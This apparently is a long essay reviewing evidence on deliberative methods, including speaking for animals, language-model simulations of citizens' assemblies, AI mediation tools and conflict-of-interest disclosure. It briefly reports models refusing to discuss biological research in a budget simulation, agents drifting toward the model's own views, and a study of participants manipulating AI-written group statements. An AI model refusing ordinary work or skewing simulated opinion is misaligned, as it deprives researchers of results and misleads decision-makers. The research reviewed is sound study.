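The Empathy Project's *What is an Interspecies Council?* describes an event in East London where about 30 people responded to the British government's draft Land Use Framework. Each spoke for a different being, such as River, Mayfly, Sheep or Bramley Apple Tree. Participedia's *Interspecies Council* classifies the method as suitable for subjects with low polarisation. An argument about poultry sheds between farmers and animal advocates would probably be too polarised for it.

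DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, brought together people doing this kind of work in June 2024. In *More-than-human governance experiments in Europe*, Chwalisz and Reid (2024) report that most of the projects used some form of role-playing. They say that critics were among those missing from the discussion, that the cost of evaluation is one of the challenges, and that it is "far from obvious" how or whether to involve other species in governance. They describe the projects but do not test whether any of the methods works.

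Animals in the Room, an international group of philosophers, scientists and animal-welfare specialists, puts more weight on evidence from the animals themselves. In *Animals in the Room*, Challenger suggests presenting video, sound recordings and observations of behaviour as testimony. One member spent many hours watching koi and learned how important water flow is to them. Someone only imagining life as a fish might never have mentioned this. According to Positive News' *Giving non-human beings a seat at the table*, the group is also working on conflicts between people and bears in Europe.

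*Transforming human-bear coexistence from the bottom up* describes a similar effort by the charity Rewilding Apennines and its partners in the Italian Apennines. Bear representatives sat with farmers, hunters, beekeepers and tourism operators on three municipal committees, which produced plans for measures such as bear-proof bins and fences. Farmers and beekeepers have their own reasons to want fences that keep bears out, so they might have agreed to much of this without a bear representative. Running a few committees without one would have helped to test this.

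Challenger says that nobody yet knows whether including animals changes decisions, and argues that they should be included even if it doesn't. On this view, anyone affected by a decision has a claim to take part in it. In *Who Speaks for Deer?*, Vrla (2019) starts from the same principle and considers the objections that including animals is unnecessary, illegitimate or impractical. Vrla also surveyed American adults and found that seeing a photograph of the animal affected their support for giving it a representative, so even the decision to include a species may depend on how the convener presents it.

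DemocracyNext and the University of Sydney are planning two experiments that may provide better evidence on including animals and the natural world, one in Australian planning for climate adaptation and one in a European citizens' assembly. According to the University of Sydney's *Including the more-than-human in decision making* (2025), they were still looking for an assembly that would meet in 2026 or 2027.

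### Information without a role

People can also change their minds about animals without anyone taking the role of an animal. In *Deliberative Democracy in Action*, Garner reviewed deliberative forums on animal protection and found some shift in opinion towards greater protection. The documented shifts all came from the information participants received, which Garner separates from the deliberation itself, and there was no evidence that participants' values had changed.

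Advocates who hold strong positions may change their views less. The Boyd Group, a forum on animal experiments, brought together representatives of organisations on both sides. Deliberation softened some views and produced some compromises, but not the transformation some theorists had predicted.

A Danish citizens' assembly on pig farming drew on specialists instead. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Fewer pigs, more space*, two animal ethicists and an animal-welfare researcher accompanied the assembly and judged that its members had received balanced information. Because they had taken part in the process, an outside review would carry more weight. Still, if members can learn what matters to animals from people who study them, the invented developer needs to know what a person speaking as a hen would add.

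### Corrected neglect or obedience

Suppose 64% of participants support the developer's animal principle when nobody has a special role, and 80% do when one member of each group speaks for hens. The role may have made people consider an interest they had overlooked, or participants may have given the answer they thought the convener wanted.

It isn't in itself a problem if the representative argues a position only because they were assigned it. A defence lawyer does the same for a client, and the trial is fairer as a result. The important question is why the other members changed their opinions, so the developer should report those opinions separately, as the Kochi researchers did, and collect them in private. The Kochi figures come from opinions that students voiced in front of the representative, so politeness may have influenced them.

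To help separate the two explanations, the developer could also test a role for a different interest, with one member speaking for the ordinary user who wants a recipe without a lecture. Most participants are such users, so this interest is already well represented. If the hen role works by correcting neglect, the user role should change little. If people follow whoever has an official part, the user role should lower support about as much as the hen role raised it. The developer should assign the two roles at random and give them the same speaking time, preparation and encouragement.

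| Comparison | Expected if the role corrected neglect | Expected if people were following instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A role for the ordinary user | Support stays close to 64% | Support falls to around 48% |
| Private answers after all roles have ended | Support stays close to 80% | Support falls back towards 64% |
| Answers a month later | Much of the increase remains | Little of the increase remains |

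The developer can summarise the comparison between roles by adding the two shifts:

asymmetry = (support with hen role − support with no role) + (support with user role − support with no role)

If the user role lowers support to 48%, the asymmetry is 16 − 16 = 0, as simple obedience predicts. If support falls only to 61%, the asymmetry is 16 − 3 = 13 points. Detecting that reliably would take about 90 groups of ten for each of the three versions, assuming the same resemblance within groups as before (ρ = 0.05). Detecting the hen role's own effect would take only about 18 groups per version, so a developer with a small budget could find out that the role works without finding out why.

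A result of zero wouldn't prove that the group was merely obedient, because both speakers might have raised good points it had missed. Assigning someone to speak for the user is useful only if the user's interests were already well represented. The developer could check this by counting how often groups without assigned roles mentioned each interest.

The later measurements also need careful interpretation. In the Finnish immigration experiment, a large effect mostly faded within weeks. A shift can fade because people forget a good argument or because they never believed it. It can also last for a bad reason, since people who spend a day arguing for hens may persuade themselves or want to appear consistent. The members who had no role are again the better guide.

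Some evidence suggests that effects can last. Researchers in Bangladesh followed 300 households for three months. Those who considered the perspectives of past, present and future generations before discussing their diet reported a sustained increase in eating organic vegetables, about twice the increase among those who only discussed their diet. But households reported their own consumption, and people may buy organic vegetables for their own health, so this isn't clear evidence of sacrifice for future people.

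The developer should add a version in which groups receive the same facts about hens but nobody represents them. If support also reaches 80% in that version, the facts alone were enough, as Garner's findings would suggest. The developer could then put those facts in the briefing, where critics can check them more easily than they can check a performance.

None of these comparisons would show that the representative had described hens' interests correctly. A persuasive speaker could get the group to stop neglecting hens and still be wrong about what hens need. One partial check is to have several people prepare the role separately, some from imagination and some from research on hen behaviour, and compare what they ask for. If one asks for more space, another for an end to egg farming and a third for better feed, the group's recommendation may depend on who was chosen to represent the hens.

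Conveners must also choose the number of representatives. In Kochi, one member in three spoke for later groups. The organisers of De-Mooo-cracy gave living cows four of the six places because policies on relations between cows and humans affect more cows than people. By the same reasoning, hens would get nearly every seat in an assembly on poultry sheds. A convener who gives them one seat in ten makes an equally consequential judgement and should test at least one other number.

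## Simulated deliberations in which language models stand in for people

Testing one pair of briefings properly could take 16 assemblies and 800 people. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, say a citizens' assembly typically has 50 to 200 members, and they list trained facilitators, careful sampling, venues and payments among the costs of deliberating in person. A designer who replaces the members with language models avoids most of these costs. Each model receives a persona, which is a description of someone to play, and the models then exchange messages. The designer can run thousands of these discussions and randomly vary several design elements in each.

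Simulation also allows a comparison that human assemblies can't make. The invented developer could give 50 personas the animal scientist's briefing, erase the conversation, and give the same 50 the farmer's. Who took part could then no longer explain a difference in the results. But extra runs reduce only part of the error:

error = chance variation between simulated groups + difference between the models and people

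A few thousand runs make the chance variation tiny but do not reduce the difference between models and people. A simulation can therefore give a very precise answer that is wrong about the public.

### Five agents dividing a budget

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) began with 1,000 simulated deliberations in which agents wrote rules for swarms of AI systems. The agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest point the software allowed. The team then chose a task with a built-in conflict, in which agents divided 100% of an AI safety budget among four priorities on each of six topics. For AI and privacy, the priorities were requiring consent to use personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting as little data as possible, and giving people ownership of their data. None of the topics concerned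 animals or future people.

Each deliberation had five agents, and each agent represented one of 368 personas. Each agent first interviewed its persona, which was also a language model. The five agents then took turns posting messages, and another model, the Policy Writer, drafted a budget after each round. The team started 6,000 deliberations and dropped 53 because models refused to discuss biological research, leaving 5,947.

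To measure influence, Anthis and colleagues compared the budget a persona wanted beforehand (p) with the group's final budget (g):

similarity = 100 − ½ × (|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|)

Suppose a persona wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group settles on 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the similarity is 100 − 20 = 80. The formula halves the sum because every point taken from one priority goes to another and would otherwise count twice. Scores range from 0, for budgets that fund none of the same priorities, to 100, for identical budgets.

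Influence shows up as a difference in average scores between agents randomly assigned different settings. A high score alone doesn't prove influence, because a persona may have wanted what the group would have chosen anyway.

The team randomised six factors for each agent: message length (from about 5 to 100 words), cooperativeness, analytical style, whether the agent stated its persona's preferred percentages, its place in the speaking order, and the model it ran on. Agents had more influence when they wrote more, cooperated less, stated their preferred percentages or spoke later. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the other four models and Mistral Large had less, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not differ detectably. Analytical style, which ranged from personal stories and emotional appeals to structured logic, had no significant effect (p = 0.568).

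A second experiment found the same pattern in 6,000 deliberations that used only Google's Gemini models. The table shows the effect of moving each factor from one end of its range to the other, calculated from the experiment's published estimates.

| Change to one agent | Change in similarity to its persona's budget |
| --- | --- |
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | +3.4 points |
| Lowest cooperativeness instead of highest | +3.1 |
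| Stating preferred percentages instead of no numbers | +2.5 |
| Exaggerating those percentages instead of giving no numbers | +2.1 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | +1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | +1.3 |
| Most analytical style instead of least | −0.1 (not significant) |

These effects are small on a 100-point scale but large compared with the benefit of having an agent take part at all. The final budget scored an average of 75.0 with personas whose agents took part and 68.8 with personas whose agents did not, a difference of 6.2 points. Writing 100 words instead of 5 was worth more than half that difference. A convener who lets participants instruct their own agents would give an advantage to those who know which instructions work.

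The null result for analytical style is more informative than the survey nulls on AI wording. Its 90% interval, calculated from the published figures, extends only about half a point either side of zero, so an equivalence test with a one-point margin would rule out effects larger than one point, but only for these models. Anthis and colleagues included the factor partly because field experiments had found that sharing personal experiences can change people's political attitudes. A developer who relied on the simulation might conclude that a witness's personal story makes no difference, and could be badly mistaken.

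The experiment also compared agents within a group rather than groups run under different designs. An agent that writes 100 words while the other four write 5 each gains an advantage, but if a convener tells all five to write 100, none does, and the final budget may or may not change. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their task makes changes in the collective result hard to identify. Testing a briefing would require randomising whole groups, as it would with people, but simulated groups cost little to run.

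### What 746 people tested

Anthis and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 746 Americans. Each person tried three ways of dividing a budget, in random order and on randomly chosen topics. In one, the person talked directly with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In another, an agent interviewed the person and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single model interviewed the person and wrote the budget without any discussion.

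People preferred taking part themselves, which they rated 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single model. They judged the first two about equally fair. In the headline result, representation by an agent recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion. That figure matches a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. The figure calculated from the published effects is 58% using the final side-by-side ratings and 40% using the ratings people gave during the process.

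The study therefore supports the claim that people find agent representation acceptable, at least compared with the single model. It doesn't test whether the simulated effects on influence hold for people, because it didn't measure whether a person who wrote longer messages or spoke last got a budget closer to the one they wanted. Participants never deliberated with another human, and they split evenly when asked to compare being represented by an agent with talking to other people.

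Participants' own preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 points in direct discussion and 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Some of that change may be noise, since people who fill in four percentages twice seldom give the same answers. A control group that did so with no deliberation in between would have shown how much. The 1.5-point difference between the two processes is easier to interpret, and suggests that people reconsider slightly more when they have to argue for themselves.

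### When a model writes the group's statement

Some of the simulated effects may come from the Policy Writer, which might give more weight to long messages or to the last one before it writes a draft. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of agents persuading each other. If a convener will use the same software to draft the conclusions of the real exercise, a simulation tests that software directly, and how closely the agents resemble people matters much less.

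The best-known software of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built to find common ground among people who disagree. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Participants write short opinions, and one model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a ranked-voting rule picks the winner using these predictions instead of votes cast by the participants. The participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

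The order in which a model reads participants' opinions shouldn't affect the statement it writes. To reduce any such effect, the system's developers shuffled the opinions behind each question about 20 times. For 301 questions about whether a policy should go ahead, this produced 6,020 versions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used this collection to study deliberate manipulation. On a sample of 62 questions, it found that a single participant could often change the position of an AI-written statement, most easily when the group was closely divided. The shuffled versions would also suit a simpler test of how often the statement takes the same position when only the order changes.

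Evidence from other kinds of text on whether input order affects AI summaries is mixed. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that a speaker's place in a debate affected how much of their contribution AI summaries covered and how accurately. Telling the models to give every speaker equal attention had no significant effect on this bias, but summarising in stages reduced it. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites earlier research in which some models favoured the documents they read first only mildly and others did so strongly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists order bias among the weaknesses of AI summaries, but its appendix reports no consistent effect of input order. A convener can't assume its own model is free of order bias, but can check by shuffling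 the input.

Zhu and colleagues have stronger evidence about minority views. They collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions and had 18 models summarise them, and the summaries systematically under-represented minority positions. To score so many summaries, the team trained a separate model on ratings from 4,500 people. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.48, so they are better evidence about the general pattern than about any single summary. The bias isn't inevitable. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine's first statements weighted minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that its revisions gave them more weight than that. If 5 of 300 participants mention hens, whether readers of the summary learn of it could depend on the software used.

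*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of producing a group statement. One was the method used on Habermolt, a public website where each user's AI agent submits an opinion, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks the proposals. A ranked-voting rule then picks the winner. The other nine methods included asking one model to read all the opinions and write a statement. The comparison covered ten of the site's deliberations, and two AI judges assessed how well each statement represented the agents and how easily a policymaker could act on it.

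| Method | Preferred to the basic single-model statement (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Ease of acting on it, from 1 to 5 (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents propose and rank | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Single model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Single model, basic instructions | 50% / 50% (by definition) | 1.8 / 1.4 |

Low and colleagues conclude that no method is best on both measures. A statement that specifies who must do what by when will lose some supporters, while one that everybody accepts tends to be vague. A developer might find that "the model should respect animals" wins every ranking but gives the model no guidance on poultry sheds.

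That trade-off is plausible, but its size depends on which model judges the statements. Low and colleagues say that agents did not recognise the specific statement as theirs. The GPT judge's results support this, since it preferred that statement for only 26% of agents, but the Claude judge preferred it for 87%. No people rated the statements. When Zhu and colleagues compared general-purpose models' ratings of summaries with people's, the correlations never exceeded 0.4, so people's ratings might have matched either judge's or neither's.

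### Whether agents deliberate as people do

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compares simulated deliberation with human benchmarks. The study covers 1,980 runs with groups of five language-model agents, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered. In a third of the runs, the agents answered a survey twice with no discussion in between, which shows how much answers change without it. The models scored about the same as people on an automated measure of respect, justification and engagement (2.94 against 2.98 on a scale from 0 to 4).

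They did worse on the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether a group shares an understanding of how reasons connect to policies. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For each pair of participants, the researcher calculates how strongly their ratings correlate and how strongly their rankings do:

index = 1 − 2 × average gap between the two correlations

Two people who disagree about everything can still score well on the index if they disagree about the policies roughly as much as about the considerations. Deliberation raised the index by 0.099 in the human assemblies and by about 0.029 among models with detailed instructions. With only 12 topics, the uncertainty ranges for these two figures overlap, so the models' shortfall is less certain than the averages suggest.

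The results on diversity are much clearer. Before deliberating, the agents' survey answers were about a third as far apart as people's. People's answers then moved closer together, while the agents' moved slightly further apart. These results are partly due to the main study's design, which gave all five agents the same instructions and no personas. They are a good reason not to simulate an assembly that way, but they don't show whether personas would fix the problem.

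In a pilot of 60 deliberations, Flechtner gave agents personas based on real participants' answers. The agents started about 50% farther apart than people do. This may also be an effect of the design, since the software sorted participants into five clusters and gave each cluster one agent. On one topic, a single participant out of 29 formed a whole cluster and so got a fifth of the seats. During discussion, the agents came to agree more on the considerations but not on the policies. In the human assemblies, agreement grew on both, and more on the policies. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, so it is tentative evidence of a problem.

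Better information about a person can help a language model stand in for them. On Habermolt, opinions that agents wrote from a general memory of their users resembled one another more than opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. But only 33 opinions in the comparison came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may have been unusual.

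### Agents that move without being persuaded

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful control in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They put agents with Korean personas in groups of six, three on each side of a policy question, and had them debate for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides, depending on the model. The team then repeated the exercise as a "sealed monologue", in which each agent could see only its own earlier messages. In five of the six models, the groups' final positions were, on average, nearly the same as after the debate.

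Most of the agents' changes of mind happened even without arguments, although someone reading the transcripts would naturally have credited the courteous arguments that came before them. On six of seven questions, groups also ended in similar positions whether all, half or none of the agents had started in favour, and those positions were on the side that most personas had chosen in an earlier survey. This is what one would expect if the agents were drifting towards the model's own tendency.

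The personas had not matched the public in that survey either. Across demographic groups, their answers to eight policy questions differed from those of real Koreans by an average of 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons between groups, such as older and younger people, the personas got the direction of the difference right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with ten ties.

Jang and colleagues also compared their simulation with a real deliberation, in which a panel of South Koreans considered in 2017 whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for finishing them was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after the panel had studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. The team built 498 agents from survey records, matching the panel's initial opinions, sex and age, and gave them summaries of both sides' arguments. After the agents debated, their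 support ranged from 31% to 49% depending on the model, which would have led a convener to expect the panel to reject the reactors.

The simulated session was much simpler than the real one, which had experts and moderators, and the agents had only five facts about each person. Both limitations could explain part of the error. The models' knowledge of the real outcome can't easily explain it, because they correctly named the panel's recommendation when asked directly, but their agents still opposed it.

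### How far a briefing moves a persona

A developer would most like to use simulation to estimate the effect of a briefing. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested this using America in One Room, a 2019 event in which 526 registered voters read balanced material and deliberated on five areas of policy. Personas matched to the participants received the same material. Hostility toward supporters of the other party fell by 0.21 points among participants, on a scale from 0 to 10. It fell by 1.04 to 1.42 points among personas on three models, five to seven times as much. It barely changed among personas on DeepSeek V3 and rose by 0.50 points among those on GPT-5.1.

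The comparison isn't exact, because the people also met in small groups and questioned experts, while the personas only read. But the five models had the same material and questions, and they disagreed even about the direction of change. The study by Jang and colleagues included some of the stronger models released since then, and these did no better at reproducing how the Korean panel's opinions changed.

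Wali and Tayyab also replaced the political material with encyclopaedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Personas run on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the shift among people who read about politics and talked to each other. Without this control, a researcher could easily mistake the effect of reading any text for the effect of a briefing.

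For models that exaggerate, Wali and Tayyab suggest running a small human deliberation and scaling the simulated shifts to match. If personas move six times as far as people, the developer would divide the personas' shifts by six. This could work for questions similar to those in the human deliberation, but it is risky for others because a model's errors vary by subject. GPT-5.1's personas moved in the opposite direction from people on four of the five questions about the other party, but on only 12 of 47 questions about policy.

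### Choosing what to test on people

Simulation is still a good way to find design choices worth testing on people. Suppose the invented developer is considering 12, including the choice of witness, the seed statements, the speaking order and the software that writes the summary, but can afford to test only two with human groups. It could simulate all 12 on several companies' models and repeat each simulation with two controls, sealed monologues and an irrelevant briefing. It would then give priority in the human tests to the choices that changed the result on most models, and by clearly more than in the controls.

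The developer shouldn't treat the other ten choices as harmless. The null result for analytical style shows that the screening can miss a choice that may matter to people. The developer should reserve some of its human tests for choices that earlier research on people gives reason to suspect, whatever the simulation found.

Simulated deliberations might also reveal gaps in an agenda. Jang and colleagues found that their agents produced varied arguments for both sides, and they consider the agents more promising for collecting arguments than for predicting opinions. Their study had no benchmark for checking whether the agents covered the arguments people would make. Still, if a simulation revealed that the agenda for poultry sheds never mentions hens, the developer could consider adding them without knowing how many people would have raised the point.

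The budget topics of Anthis and colleagues did not include animals, and neither did the Korean questions, so these studies can't show in which direction a simulation would misjudge how far people would move on that subject. There is reason to expect some error, because developers train models on how to handle it. Anthropic's constitution lists animal welfare among the values its model should weigh, and the model has still had that training when it plays a poultry farmer. If Anthropic used its own model to simulate the public, a rule about animals already in its constitution could produce apparent public support for keeping the rule.

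Suppose support for the animal principle among the personas rises from 64% to 82% after the animal scientist's briefing. If it also rises to about 80% after the farmer's briefing, and after an article about chess, the scientist's evidence probably had little to do with the increase. If it rises only after the scientist's briefing, the developer has found a briefing effect in the model and has a good reason to try both briefings on people. The developer still has no estimate of how many points people's support would shift. Using models from several companies wouldn't provide that estimate, since those models may have learned similar views about animals from similar text.

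## Whether reporting sensitivity answers the steering objection

Suppose the invented developer tests its two briefings on 962 participants, divided into 104 small groups. Half the groups hear the animal scientist and half hear the poultry farmer. Everyone then votes on a clause instructing the model to weigh harm to animals. The developer publishes a sensitivity report, which shows how the result changed with the design. The table gives two results the developer might have to publish, with 95% intervals that assume the same correlation within groups as before (ρ = 0.05).

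| | Support after the farmer's briefing | Support after the scientist's briefing | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First result | 72% (67–77%) | 81% (77–85%) | 9 points (3–15) |
| Second result | 44% (39–49%) | 61% (56–66%) | 17 points (10–24) |

With the first result, the developer can claim that most participants supported the clause after each briefing, and under majority rule it can add the clause. It can't claim that the briefing made no difference. Nor can it claim that people would support the clause after any fair briefing, because it tried only two. Under Snohomish County's 80% rule, the clause would fail with the 72% support it got after one briefing and narrowly pass with the 81% it got after the other.

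The developer can conclude much less from the second result. It can report that support depends on which witness people hear, but not that the public wants or rejects the clause. Averaging the two briefings gives 52.5%, which looks like a narrow majority. If the developer had also tested a second farmer and got 44% again, the average would have been 49.7%, and the majority would have disappeared without anybody changing their mind. The developer could still add the clause as its own decision, but it shouldn't say that the public asked for it.

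### Admitting an interest

Publishing both briefings answers most of the concealment charge, but only for the choices the report covers. Readers who compare the two briefings wouldn't learn that the developer had vetoed a third. The report should therefore also list the witnesses the developer rejected and name whoever made each decision.

However, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make biased advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes an experiment in which 147 students acted as estimators or advisers for six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar from a distance for about ten seconds and earned more the closer they came to its value. Advisers, who had examined the jar closely, wrote down a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was too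 high. In one version, a note in large bold type told estimators that their adviser earned more when the estimate was too high.

| What advisers earned more for | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High estimates, with no note | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High estimates, with a note | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

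The note led advisers to exaggerate by another $4. Estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for this, and their errors grew. The jars held $18.16 on average, so the average estimate with the note was almost exactly right, but only because the exaggeration happened to offset students' tendency to undervalue the jars. A second experiment, with 261 participants, used houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Participants could judge these prices fairly well. Advisers with a conflict suggested an average of $236,137 when nobody disclosed it and $255,394 when they had to disclose it themselves. A later replication also found more biased advice after disclosure. It found little or no sign that estimators did worse, although they were worse off with disclosure when the researcher pooled the two studies.

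Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the audience to discount their advice, or they may feel freer to mislead people who have been warned. Disclosure can also put pressure on the audience. In another experiment, advisers who stood to gain recommended the worse of two prize draws. Without disclosure, 52% of people followed this advice, compared with 81% when the adviser had written out the conflict by hand. People who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt uncomfortable rejecting it because that would imply the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when an outside source disclosed the conflict privately, and people followed the bad advice less often when they could choose in private or after a delay.

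These experiments tested only a statement of interest. A sensitivity report also estimates how much the developer's choice mattered, which should help readers correct for it. But a developer who knows that a second briefing will appear beside the first may worry less about making the first one fair. The experiments also suggest precautions, such as having somebody outside the company tell participants what the developer stands to gain, and keeping participants' votes secret.

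Some experiments have found that disclosure does reduce bias. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that those experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. In one, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many recommended figures outside it, which later feedback exposed. In another, anyone who punished bad advice could be certain of punishing the right person. A slanted briefing is rarely so obvious. The developer's staff may sincerely believe that the animal scientist is the best witness, and no later feedback will show whether they were right. Loewenstein and colleagues warn against letting disclosure replace efforts to remove the conflict itself. Removing it here would mean letting someone with no stake in the answer choose the witnesses.

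### Whether the public trusts a process it knows more about

Conveners may also hope that openness will earn trust. In spring 2021 Finland's environment ministry commissioned a jury of 33 citizens to comment on proposed climate measures. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, used this jury in a survey experiment with 2,992 Finns. They randomly varied whether people read that university researchers had organised the jury, that its members reflected the population, that its members had questioned experts, and what the jury had recommended about food prices.

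None of the three design features had a detectable effect on overall trust, measured from 0 to 10. The 90% intervals, calculated from the published figures, extend no more than about a quarter of a point from zero, so any effects were small. Reading the recommendation raised trust by about 0.3 points. Himmelroos and colleagues call this a very large effect, but by their figures it explained less than 1% of the variation in trust. They had chosen a recommendation that the jury found acceptable, for cheaper climate-friendly food with no artificial price rises. Readers may have trusted the jury more because they liked what it recommended, and a recommendation to make meat more expensive might have lowered their trust.

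Himmelroos and colleagues cite an American experiment by Már and Gastil in which telling people that a citizens' panel had heard advocates for and against a proposal made the panel seem less legitimate. A developer that advertises its two briefings could get the same reaction.

In 2022, researchers tested the effect of less flattering information about Luxembourg's national climate assembly. They told some members of the public one true fact each about its membership and told a control group nothing. On average, none of the facts changed how willing people were to accept the assembly's recommendations. But people who already viewed the assembly favourably became less willing after learning that it had too few members with little education, or too many who supported the government or favoured climate policy. The unflattering facts did not change sceptics' willingness, but it rose from an average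 of 5.9 to 6.4 out of 10 after they read that the assembly had the right share of Luxembourg nationals. These differences came from 12 comparisons and none had a p-value below 0.02, so some may be due to chance.

If the pattern is real, a convener that publishes an honest sensitivity report could lose some supporters without winning over many critics. Conveners may dislike such reports for that reason, but it is a poor reason to withhold them, because the supporters in Luxembourg who lost confidence had learned something true.

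The experiment closest to the invented case concerns who picks the witnesses. Members of the 2025 Dutch citizens' assembly on climate had a large say in which experts they heard. In *The Experts the People Want*, Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik test whether telling the public this increases its trust in the expert information, because people may think organisers who choose the experts are steering the assembly. None of these experiments showed people a sensitivity report. In *Scenario Experiments*, Werner and Muradova recommend survey experiments for studying how outsiders judge an assembly, but note that effects in this field are usually small, so a convincing test would need a large sample.

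### Biased compared with what?

A sensitivity report adds a measurement to the dispute over bias. In the first invented result, changing the witness moved support by 9 points, but that figure only compares the two briefings with each other and doesn't show how far either is from a fair one. If groups that heard both witnesses for equal lengths of time gave 75% support, the developer could say that hearing only the scientist raised support by 6 points and hearing only the farmer lowered it by 3. A critic who thinks equal time is the wrong standard, perhaps because one witness has much better evidence, would reject both figures.

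One response is to stop looking for a single fair figure. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Stirling, a British researcher on science policy, argues that experts should give "plural and conditional" advice, which presents several reasonable interpretations and states the assumptions and values behind each. The developer would then report 72% support among people who heard mainly about farmers' costs and 81% among people who heard mainly about pain in poultry, rather than their average, 76.5%.

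Stirling's examples suggest that decision-makers can work with advice like this. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee publishes its members' conflicting recommendations and their reasons, and still sets an interest rate. When Stirling and colleagues mapped experts' differing views on genetically modified crops, several civil servants said the results would be "absolutely no use" for making policy, but Mo Mowlam, the responsible minister, welcomed having the alternatives laid out. A British scientific review of the same crops in 2003 set out its disagreements openly, and Stirling found that this helped supporters and opponents work together. This openness also made pressure easier to see, because the minutes recorded covert attempts to damage Stirling's career. These are one participant's recollections of a few cases, so they show that the approach is workable but not that it usually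 improves decisions.

The statistician Andrea Saltelli has proposed a more thorough check, called sensitivity auditing. An ordinary sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs and measures how much the output changes. An audit also examines who built the model, for what purpose, and what they took for granted. According to the STEPS Centre's *A manifesto for models*, a group of researchers that included Stirling similarly urged modellers, in *Nature* in 2020, to examine their assumptions, attend to framing, avoid spurious precision and acknowledge ignorance. An audit of the developer's exercise would cover matters that comparing briefings cannot, such as why participants could vote only for or against one clause, and what the developer had told its investors about sales to poultry companies.

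### Who chooses the alternatives

The convener who chose the original design usually also chooses what to compare it with, and can use that choice to steer the reported sensitivity. A developer that wants the clause could compare the animal scientist with a vet who holds the same views, find 80% and 82% support, and announce that the result is robust. A developer that doesn't want it could compare the scientist with someone who calls for an end to all farming, find that support falls sharply, and announce that the public has no settled view. The developer could publish a second report on its choice of alternatives, but somebody would have to choose the comparisons in that one too.

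Because this regress has no natural end, no report can prove that the design didn't matter, but some reports provide stronger evidence than others. If the developer's opponents wrote one of the briefings and the clause still won a majority, a critic who still alleges bias has to describe another defensible briefing that would have defeated the clause. The developer can then test that briefing. Each time the clause still wins, the charge of bias becomes less plausible.

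For this to work, critics need real power over some of the alternatives. Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation*, notes that the Jefferson Center, an American organiser of citizens' juries, sets up a committee of four to ten people with different views to advise on the agenda and witnesses. That committee can only advise, but the invented developer could go further and let a poultry producers' association, an animal charity and a consumer group each write one briefing, with an outside editor allowed to remove only false statements.

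Critics can abuse this power as well. If the clause must win under every briefing, each extra briefing gives it another chance to fail. Suppose true support is 55% whatever people hear, and the developer tests ten briefings on groups as large as those in the table. At least one result would fall below 50% by chance about 28% of the time. The developer should set the number of briefings in advance and retest any briefing that produces a surprising failure before acting on the result. It also has to decide which critics to invite, and who should write on behalf of hens or people who will be born in 2090.

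Preregistration deals with a different kind of abuse. If the developer publishes the briefings, sample size and scoring rule before anyone votes, it can't test ten pairs of briefings and report only the pair it likes best. But it can still preregister a comparison that is unlikely to show a difference, such as one between the scientist and the like-minded vet, so critics need to see the plan while they can still change it.

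### A menu of results

A wide range of results gives decision-makers more to choose from. Stirling describes 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different ways of producing energy. Many reported little or no uncertainty, but together they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Stirling uses them to show what is wrong with relying on a single definitive study, but a minister could also pick a technology first and then cite the study that ranks it highest.

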